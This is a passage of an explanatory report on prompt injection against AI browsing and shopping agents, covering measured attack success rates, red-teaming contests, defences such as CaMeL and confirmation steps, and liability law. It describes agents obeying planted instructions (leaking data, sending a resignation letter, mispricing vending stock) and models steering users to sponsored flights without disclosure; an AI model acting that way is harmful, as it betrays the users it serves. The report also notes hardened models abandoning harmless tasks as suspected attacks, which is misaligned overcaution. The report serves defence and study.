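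| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Unclear | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Unclear | 4.20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 2025 | Email, adaptive | Several | Unclear | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Email, adaptive | Several | Unclear | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | October 2026 | BrowseSafe++, adaptive | 64 | Off | 92.9% |

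Newer models have already replaced some of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, came out on 17 November.

 The rows can't be ranked against one another, because almost every column changes the result.

The agent's environment can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, with no safeguards, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so someone running a shopping agent would learn little from the coding result.

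Test results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI trained both GPT-5.6 and Astra on injections written by GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and then tested them with GPT-Red's attacks. A model may resist the attacker it was trained against better than it resists others, so outside tests such as Gray Swan's are a useful check. Gray Swan's benchmark for Astra consisted of 1,810 attacks selected from competitions earlier in 2026. The Claude results may come from a different selection, so 2.0% and 8.5% may not be directly comparable.

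Comparisons within one test are more informative. With 200 attempts, safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic made a similar comparison for its Chrome extension, testing the model without safeguards, with the original ones and with improved ones. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra is harder to interpret, because OpenAI says that Astra had its safeguards on but doesn't say whether Sol did. Some of the gain may therefore come from the safeguards.

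Opus 5 was vulnerable in none of the 129 browser scenarios, but if those were a random sample of the scenarios an agent might face, it could still be vulnerable in up to 2.3% of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

### Public competitions

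In red-teaming competitions, people try to make AI systems misbehave, usually for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one where 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and meet rules for concealing it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

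That definition is stricter than most, which lowers the rates. But participants could see the whole conversation, which made attacking easier than it is for someone who publishes a page and waits. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

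Gray Swan has run 19 such challenges since September 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched them in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. In the November challenge, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table above omits this rate because the challenge was not limited to prompt injection.

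Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. Many of these successes may be variations on the same idea. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. So a tester should group similar attacks before counting them.

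### What repetition does to a small rate

A low rate per attempt can still give an attacker a good chance over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

    chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%, and it takes 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

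The formula needs a success rate for single attempts, but developers don't always publish one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate against Anthropic's browser agent. The attacker in that test tries and combines many techniques, so the 1% may already include repeated attempts. If it does, using it in the formula would count those attempts twice.

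Attempts are often not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. The table shows the formula's results for the first-attempt rates from two of the tests above.

| Model and test | First attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, BrowseSafe++ | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
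| GPT-5.5, BrowseSafe++ | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2, BrowseSafe++ | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.4% |

The formula gives too high a figure when some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent always obeys on one page in 100 and never on the rest. Its average rate is 1%, but trying one page picked at random 100 times still gives only a 1% chance of success, because the result never changes. Repeating the same attack in slightly different words has a similar effect.

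It gives too low a figure when the attacker learns from failures, as in the BrowseSafe++ runs, where the attacker started with a generic instruction and revised it in later attempts to suit the target. Both effects can occur in the same test, and the measured rate shows only which was larger.

Results for different users' agents aren't independent either, because many of them run the same model. If 10,000 agents visit a page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successful attacks is 10. But if the 0.1% is an average over many different pages, almost none or nearly all of the agents may obey a particular page. An operator that confirms one success should therefore test the same page on its other agents immediately, rather than use the average rate to estimate their risk.

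## Protecting an agent that reads untrusted pages

No operator can keep its agent away from every attacked page, and no model resists every injected instruction. An operator can still use several layers of protection. Some make the model less likely to obey the page, while others limit what the agent can do if it obeys. The first layer is the model's training, and the last is the user's approval of a payment.

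### Training the model to rank instructions

AI developers train models to follow an order of authority called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists four sources that a model may have to rank: safety policies in system messages, product guidance from developers, requests from users, and information found online. When they conflict, the model should follow the most trusted one. If a user asks about bin charges and the council's page contains an instruction to send an email, the agent should report the charges and not send the email.

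In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a training dataset for this skill. Training GPT-5 Mini on it raised the model's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Developers can also train a model against an automated attacker. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a failure. The defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and still finished their original task, since a model could otherwise resist every attack by doing nothing. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's hardest test of direct injection, Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, and OpenAI found no loss of normal capabilities.

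Models are less reliable at resisting instructions in outside content. TechRepublic reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but on 3.77% of attacks in content that an agent processes, about 75 times the rate. GPT-6 Sol shows a similar gap, scoring 99.99% on tests of instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect injection, according to 鲍. This may be because a hierarchy test presents a clear conflict between labelled sources, whereas a web page can make an instruction look like an ordinary part of the task.

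The developer pays for this training, so it costs an operator little beyond the price of a newer model. However, it can make a model too quick to treat harmless text as an attack. OpenAI observed that its models sometimes mistook obstacles in safety tests for prompt injections. A shopping agent that made the same mistake might abandon an order because the shop asked it to choose a delivery date.

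### Marking and filtering page content

The operator's software can put tags around a page's text to show the model where outside content begins and ends. David C notes that Microsoft found such marking made injection harder. The tags add only a few tokens per page. But Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can influence a model more than its label does.

A filter removes part of the page before the model receives it, and the most useful part to remove is text that a person would not see. Removing all hidden text would have left only 8% of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues could still check in page elements. Their definition of hidden is broad, so this would also have removed harmless text such as pale grey writing. The operator has to load the page in a browser to work out what appears on screen, which takes longer than extracting the text. The filter also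 needs exceptions for image descriptions and for panels that open with a click.

A list of forbidden phrases is cheaper but weaker, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### What a detector's alarm is worth

A detector is a classifier, usually a separate model, that estimates whether a page contains an injected instruction. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context and adjusts Claude's behaviour when a classifier flags an attack. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, the company published attack success rates for its Chrome extension with and without safeguards:

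| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards cut the rate by 5% to 22%, and the improved ones by 80% to 86%. With the improved safeguards, even Haiku 4.5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.5 did without any. Anthropic improved both its classifiers and the way Claude responds to an alarm, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

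The table also leaves out false alarms, which matter most on the open web because injected instructions are so rare there. Take the estimate of 8 injected pages per million, and a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages:

    injected pages:        8 × 90%  =  about 7 true alarms
    clean pages:     999,992 × 1%   =  about 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,400 is real. An error rate of 1% may be optimistic, since the models in the BrowseSafe++ results above wrongly flagged at least 4% of clean pages. For half of its alarms to be real, this detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 7 clean pages per million.

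The operator therefore needs a response that it can afford to give 10,000 times for no reason:

| Response to each alarm | Cost | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|
| A person spends one minute on the page | 167 hours per million pages, or 23 hours per real injection caught | No |
| The agent abandons the task | 18% of harmless tasks lost, if each task involves 20 pages | No |
| A stronger model checks the page | An extra check on 1% of pages | Yes |
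| The agent uses another source | 1% of pages lost | Usually, unless the page is the only source |
| The agent loses its payment and email tools until the task ends | Nothing for tasks that only need an answer | Yes, for those tasks |
| The user must approve the next payment or message | An interruption only if the agent tries to pay or send something | Yes |

If the stronger model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 6 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, the two models will make some of the same mistakes, for example on security articles that quote attacks. The last response in the table rarely interrupts users because most pages don't lead to a payment or a message. If one flagged page in 100 did, users would see about 100 extra requests for approval per million pages.

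The right response to an alarm also depends on which pages the agent visits. If an attacker pushed its pages up the search results so that 1% of the pages an agent opened were injected, the same detector would raise 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones per million pages. Stopping the task would then be reasonable. An operator should estimate the rate of injected pages from its own agents' traffic before deciding how to respond to alarms.

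Better accuracy on known attacks won't solve every case. OpenAI reports that detectors placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email that looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and leads an assistant to send an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing. The email mentions a meeting that never took place, but a detector can't establish that from the email alone.

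### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

An operator can also assume that a page will sometimes mislead the model, and give the model that reads pages no access to tools. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a policy layer around an unmodified model. The layer checks each tool call according to where its data came from.

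Suppose a user wants AA batteries from whichever of two named shops charges less per battery. The product must have at least four stars and cost no more than £10, and the shop should deliver it to the user's home.

1. A planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program, shown here in simplified form:

        for shop in [shop_a, shop_b]:
            page = fetch(shop)
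            offers.add(read(page, [price, pack_size, rating]))
        best = cheapest_per_battery(offers, min_rating=4)
        buy(best, deliver_to=user.home, limit=10.00)

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the two pages and labels everything from them with the name of the shop.
3. A reading model receives each page. It has no tools and can return only the three numbers that the program asks for. Shop A sells 8 batteries for £6.00, with 4.5 stars. Shop B sells 12 for £7.80, with 4.6 stars.
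4. The interpreter works out that the batteries cost 75p each at shop A and 65p at shop B, so it picks shop B.
5. Before it pays, the interpreter checks the purchase against the operator's policy. The recipient must be a shop that the user named, the address must come from the user's account, and the total must not exceed £10. The purchase passes all three checks.
6. The interpreter pays £7.80 and gives shop B the delivery address.

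Now suppose shop B's page also contains an instruction to send the user's contacts to another website. The reading model might follow it, but it has no access to the contacts and no way to send anything, and it can return only three numbers, which leaves no room for a message. The planning model wrote the program before the agent fetched the page, and no step in the program sends contacts.

Even if every page misled the reading model, none could add a step to the program. That is a stronger form of protection than a low attack success rate, but it is limited to what the policy restricts. A policy that allowed payments to any recipient would protect the user much less.

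The design requires extra model calls, and someone has to write a policy for every tool. It is also less suited to tasks like following the setup guide on a manufacturer's page, because the planning model can't write the program in advance when the steps are on the page.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies another weakness in the language of these programs, a restricted form of Python. In Python, an error can change which steps a program runs next, which makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow. For instance, if a faulty page from shop A made the program skip that shop, the page would have influenced the purchase without adding a step. The paper suggests a stricter language that would let software check the rules before the program runs.

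### Narrow permissions

An operator can get part of this protection without rebuilding the agent. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should keep only the privileges that person would have. The writer of a web page has no right to send email from the user's account, so an agent that has just read the page shouldn't have that right either. Saxton's rule for his home system, which blocks risky tools after a page arrives, is similar.

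The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more detailed advice in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells organisations to work out how much autonomy an agent needs before they deploy it. For higher-risk uses, it recommends a sandbox (an isolated environment) and a network that blocks every connection the operator hasn't approved. Each agent should have its own identity and credentials that expire quickly. The battery agent would need to reach two shops and a payment service, but would not need the user's email password.

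Users can narrow an agent's permissions too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises them to keep the browser agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account. It also advises against broad requests, such as asking the agent to review the user's emails and take whatever action is needed.

Less is known about how much permissions help than about how much classifiers do. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that Anthropic let users restrict the agent to certain sites, blocked risky categories such as financial services, and required confirmation of high-risk actions. These measures helped cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, but this result doesn't show what permissions would achieve alone. The attack success rate also understates their benefit, because it counts an attack that wastes £5 the same as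 one that empties a bank account.

Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful, since an agent barred from financial sites can't pay a bill. Restrictions also fail when the attacker wants something the agent is allowed to do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email containing private data. CaMeL can block such a message because it checks both which tool the agent is calling and where the data in the call came from.

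OpenAI's test of an AI-run vending machine in its office shows how much the exact limit matters. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The system allowed no price below $0.50, and this limit held even though GPT-Red had completely misled the agent, but it was far too low to protect the stock. A minimum based on each item's cost would have prevented most of the loss, and a rule that customers can cancel only their own orders would have stopped the third attack.

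Saving to memory also needs permission. Chu warns that even a document retrieved in a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory, and argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another. A spending limit, for example, won't reveal that a false preference in memory caused a purchase. An operator can require approval before the agent stores anything from a web page, and can record which page each memory came from.

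Some attacks will get past the permissions, so an operator needs logs and a way to stop the agent. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may give warning. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting off its network access.

### Confirmation before payment or disclosure

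OpenAI divides an attack into a source, through which the attacker influences the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A web page can be a source, and sending information to a stranger can be a sink. An attack needs both, so an operator that can't make every page safe can still guard sinks such as payment forms and outgoing messages.

ChatGPT does this with a system called Safe Url, which checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI's browser agent is also designed to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email.

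The confirmation should show the exact action. For the batteries, it would give the shop's name, the total of £7.80, the number of batteries and the delivery address. Software should take these details directly from the payment request, because a misled agent might also write a misleading summary. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. A confirmation that showed the recipient and the full text would have given the user a good chance to stop the letter, while one that said only "Send email?" might not have helped.

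Confirmation requests take the user's time, and nearly all are for legitimate actions. By the earlier estimate, an agent reading random pages might obey an injected instruction once in 300 years. A user who approves five harmless purchases a day will soon stop reading the details. The operator can reserve confirmation for new recipients, larger sums and private information, and a signed purchase limit can cover routine orders. eWeek's figures combine confirmation with site restrictions, so they don't show how often users catch a bad action.

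### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI, Anthropic and the NCSC all expect some risk to remain, but they differ in how much they expect from better models. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams, which people reduce but never eliminate, and wrote that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. By July 2026 it was more hopeful, and predicted in its account of GPT-Red that each generation of models would help make the next more robust. It still planned to keep human testers, monitoring and layered safeguards.

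When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that no browser agent was immune. The company says it wants agents to handle valuable tasks without significant risk from injection, which is a lower bar than eliminating that risk. On its current help page for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic tells users that the extension "still carries inherent risks" despite its classifiers.

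Google researchers helped design CaMeL, which is meant to protect users even when the model remains vulnerable to prompt injection. Their research doesn't commit Google to a view on whether anyone will ever solve the problem.

The NCSC is the most cautious. David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can normally fix this flaw, but they can't fully fix it in a language model, so David C suggests that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, similarly treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from their models. In August, the NCSC advised organisations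 not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. It called this advice interim and is still preparing formal guidance.

None of this proves that prompt injection is unsolvable. David C's argument depends on how current language models work, and a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart.

### Better models or tighter limits

One reason to invest in better models is that a model that resists injection protects the user in every task, including those nobody wrote a policy for, without interrupting anyone. Progress has also been fast. One class of direct attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A better model can also protect the agent's answer. Spending limits and email permissions won't stop a page from causing an agent to report the wrong bin charge. This kind of attack succeeded most often in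 BrowseSafe++.

Limits reduce how much a successful attack can take. Suppose an agent obeys one attack in 1,000 and can spend £5,000. The expected loss is £5 per attack. A £20 limit cuts that to 2p. Without a limit, the developer would need a model that obeys only one attack in 250,000 to get the same result. An operator can set the limit in an afternoon and check that it works, and it will still apply after the next model update.

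OpenAI argues for limits on agents even though it trains its own models. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer trains the worker but expects some customers to lie, so its systems cap refunds.

The operator of an agent that can pay, delete or disclose information should put the limits first, because they restrict the damage from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The limits do little for an agent that only answers questions, so its operator should spend more on the model and on checking its answers. Most shopping agents do both, since they recommend a product before they buy it.

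### False prices and reviews

CaMeL would have stopped shop B's page from taking the user's contacts, but it would not have detected a false price. Suppose the page lists the 12 batteries at £7.80 and the checkout adds £2. The total of £9.80 is under the £10 limit, and the shop and the address are correct, so the purchase passes every check in the policy. But the batteries now cost almost 82p each, more than shop A's at 75p. A false rating would be harder to catch, because nothing at the checkout would reveal it. If the product's true rating were 3.2 stars, it would not have met the user's requirement.

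An operator can add checks on the facts themselves:

1. List the facts that decide the choice before the agent opens any page. For the batteries, these are the total price, the pack size and the rating.
2. Require the agent to return the exact words that support each fact, along with the page's address. A simple program can then search a saved copy of the page for those words and confirm that they contain the figure. This catches a price that the model misread or invented.
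3. Check that a person could see the quoted words on the page. A rating that appears only in hidden text shouldn't count.
4. Confirm each fact with a source that has its own reasons to get it right. The checkout gives the real price, the manufacturer's site can confirm the pack size, and another shop may have separate reviews. If both shops show reviews from the same supplier, they count as one source.
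5. Recalculate the choice with the confirmed figures. If the sources disagree, show the user both figures and don't buy. If there is only one source, tell the user that too.

A quotation shows only that the words were on the page, so a lie will pass the second and third checks. Only the fourth can expose it, but that check takes the most work because the agent has to open more pages. Each of those pages could contain an injected instruction, so the reading model should handle them under the same restrictions as the first page. The argument for these checks is based on how the errors arise, not on success rates like those for Anthropic's classifiers. Comparing the prices at both checkouts is probably enough for a £7.80 pack of batteries, but for a washing machine or a medicine the agent should confirm every fact that decides the choice.

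## Deciding who is responsible for an agent's choice

Even an agent that checks every fact will sometimes buy the wrong thing, and somebody has to bear the loss. The law is fairly clear about who is responsible when a seller lies, but much less clear when the agent misreads a page or obeys a stranger's instruction. In August 2026 a US appeals court noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. For now, courts and regulators have to apply older rules about contracts, advertising and faulty products.

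### One purchase with four possible causes

Suppose a user in the UK asks a shopping agent for a cordless vacuum cleaner that runs for an hour on one charge and costs no more than £200. The agent buys one for £200, and it turns out to be a bad purchase. There are four possible causes:

- The agent misread an accurate page. The listing gives a running time of 30 minutes, or 60 with a second battery sold separately, and the agent noticed only the 60.
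- The seller lied. The listing promises 60 minutes, but the battery lasts 30.
- A third party planted an instruction. A stranger's review told agents to choose this cleaner, and the agent obeyed although the listing gives 30 minutes.
- The operator favoured a sponsor. The cleaner does run for an hour, but so does another that costs £110. The maker of the dearer one pays the operator a commission, and the operator told its model to favour that maker.

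| Cause | Who is bound by the contract | Who broke a duty | Who can return the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misread the page | User and seller | Possibly the operator | Seller, if the user cancels in time; after that perhaps the operator |
| Seller lied | Seller; the user can reject the cleaner | Seller | Seller |
| Third party planted an instruction | Probably user and seller | The third party, and possibly the operator or platform | Seller, if the user cancels in time; other claims are difficult |
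| Operator favoured a sponsor | User and seller | Operator, if it hid the commission | Seller, if the user cancels in time; otherwise the operator, for the £90 difference |

It is often easiest to get the money back from an honest seller. UK consumers can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and using an agent to place the order should not remove that right. The user may have to pay the return postage, and the seller can reduce the refund if the user has handled the cleaner more than a shop would allow. US law has no such general right for online purchases. Once the 14 days are over, or if the seller has disappeared, the cause of the agent's choice matters much more.

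### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, lets software make contracts. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. So a US buyer of the vacuum cleaner can't escape the contract just because no human looked at the order.

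Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law. The official comments on the act describe an electronic agent as a tool and generally hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. The drafters were thinking of programs that follow fixed rules, but they foresaw that software might act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. They did not anticipate that one company would run the tool while millions of other people used it. The comments suggest that the user is bound to the seller, but they don't settle whether the user can recover the loss from the company running the tool.

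Section 10 lets an individual undo a transaction after making a mistake with somebody else's software, if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from the goods. A person who typed 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page could use this rule.

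The user with the wrong vacuum cleaner would find it harder, because section 10 refers to an error by the individual and the agent made this one. A court might treat the agent's error as the user's own, since the agent is the user's tool. But most shops show an order summary before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the order. The agent received that summary and the user probably did not, and the 1999 text does not specify whether showing it to the agent is enough.

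If section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. That law rarely helps a buyer who is wrong about a product unless the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A shop with an accurate page usually has no way to know that an agent misread it.

Another rule in Section 10 could become more useful. If the two sides agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. For example, a shop and an operator could agree that the agent must send back the product's main features before it pays. An operator that skipped this step would weaken its user's position.

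### False descriptions and company chatbots

If the seller lied about the running time, the user does not need to prove that anybody made a mistake. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods have to match their description, and the buyer normally has 30 days to reject them for a full refund. US sales law treats a description as a warranty if it formed part of the basis of the bargain. A claim for misrepresentation usually requires the buyer to have relied on the false statement, which the seller could dispute if only software read the page. The UK rule on descriptions avoids that dispute because the buyer only has to show that the cleaner does not match the listing.

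A company is also responsible for what its own chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot said that a traveller could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. A page the chatbot linked to gave the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the information its chatbot gave. The tribunal in British Columbia took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It awarded damages of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

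*Moffatt* comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerns a seller's chatbot, so the user could usefully cite it if the shop's own assistant had promised a full hour. It is less useful against the operator of the user's agent, because the operator never owned or sold the vacuum cleaner. A court could still apply the same reasoning about careless statements to the operator.

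### UK consumer law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes a similar view of businesses that use agents. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, says that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop can't pass a complaint on to the company that built its assistant. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the authorities may also make it compensate the consumers it harmed.

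The CMA gives the example of a deal comparison service that uses an agent to find the cheapest match for a customer's preferences. The business should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers, and the results should match what the customer asked for. A shopping agent's operator offers much the same service, so this is the closest official guidance to the vacuum cleaner case, and it counts strongly against an operator that hid its commission.

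Responsibility is less clear when an agent accidentally misreads a page. The CMA expects businesses to test an agent before release, have people check its work, and correct problems quickly, especially if the agent serves many people or vulnerable customers. The CMA does not treat every wrong result as an offence. An operator that ignored hundreds of complaints about misread battery times would be in a much weaker position than one whose agent made a single mistake.

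A fine also doesn't repay the user unless compensation comes with it. An operator with a worldwide turnover of £1 billion could be fined up to £100 million while the user remained £200 out of pocket. The user may have a separate claim, since UK law requires a business that sells a service to perform it with reasonable care and skill. If the agent misread a listing, whether the operator broke that duty would depend on what a careful operator could have prevented.

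Alongside the guidance, the CMA published research on how people use agents now, how that may change and how the law applies, according to its *Agentic AI and consumers*. Other UK regulators are less sure that the existing rules are enough. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that the forum warned in April that autonomous systems make liability, consent and user control less clear. Firms told the forum that they wanted rules tied to how much autonomy an agent has. On 30 October the forum's members issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents.

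### How readily models favour a sponsor

An operator could bias an agent with one sentence in its standing instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University and the University of Washington tested this by having 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to prioritize those airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an otherwise similar one.

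Averaged over all conditions, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias toward a brand would not affect the result.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
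| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to people whose requests suggested a well-paid job (64.1% of the time) than to people who seemed poorer (48.6%). Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to the first group 74% of the time, according to the paper's introduction. An operator that tested its agent with only one kind of customer could miss most of the bias.

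To find out what drove these choices, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted this formula for the log-odds that a model would recommend the sponsored flight:

    log-odds = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / wealth
                 + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

Here α is the model's starting preference for the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the customer's extra cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. An extra $300 counts as 0.15 for a customer with $2,000 and as 0.0015 for one with $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's extra cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This may be partly because many already favoured the sponsor so often that a higher commission could add little. A regulator therefore can't assume a small commission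 causes only a small bias.

In another experiment, the customer asked for a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of cases on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. When the models suggested the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price in 21% of cases. Checking only for false statements would therefore have missed answers that a regulator might consider misleading.

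When told to put the customer first, many models recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often in over 90% of cases. An operator that wrote such an instruction but never tested its effect would have a weak defence.

The study covers simulated bookings by models that their developers have since replaced, and it does not show that any real operator gives its agent instructions like these. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT, but an advertisement can appear next to an answer without influencing it. The result also differs from that of Allouah and colleagues, who found that a "Sponsored" badge in a mock shop made agents less likely to pick a product. That badge came from the shop, whereas the request in the booking study came from the operator, whom models learn to trust more than a web page.

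Users may be able to protect themselves against this bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that when the experiments were repeated on twelve models, adding a request of about thirty tokens removed the sponsor's advantage on every model, except for harmful products. In the original study, for example, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71% of the time. The request is worth adding to any shopping task, but a user's failure to add it would be a poor excuse for an operator that concealed a commission.

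### Product liability and new proposals

The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers little help with a bad purchase. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will cover products placed on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless.

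However, the directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person did not use for work. According to its recitals, purely financial loss does not by itself create liability under the directive. Spending €200 on the wrong vacuum cleaner is a purely financial loss. If the vacuum cleaner's battery caught fire and burned the carpet, the owner could claim for the carpet from the battery's manufacturer. The directive could also cover a defective agent that deleted the owner's family photographs.

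The directive's rules on evidence would help in a dispute over an agent. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. In the vacuum cleaner example, the court could order disclosure of the page as the agent received it and the operator's standing instructions. But the user can't rely on these rules when the only loss is money.

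A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI systems. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025, after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree. National contract and negligence law therefore still governs an agent's bad purchase in the EU. In the US, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, proposed a federal right to bring product liability claims against AI companies. The bill addressed harm from AI systems in general and did not deal specifically with orders placed by shopping agents.

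### Amazon v. Perplexity

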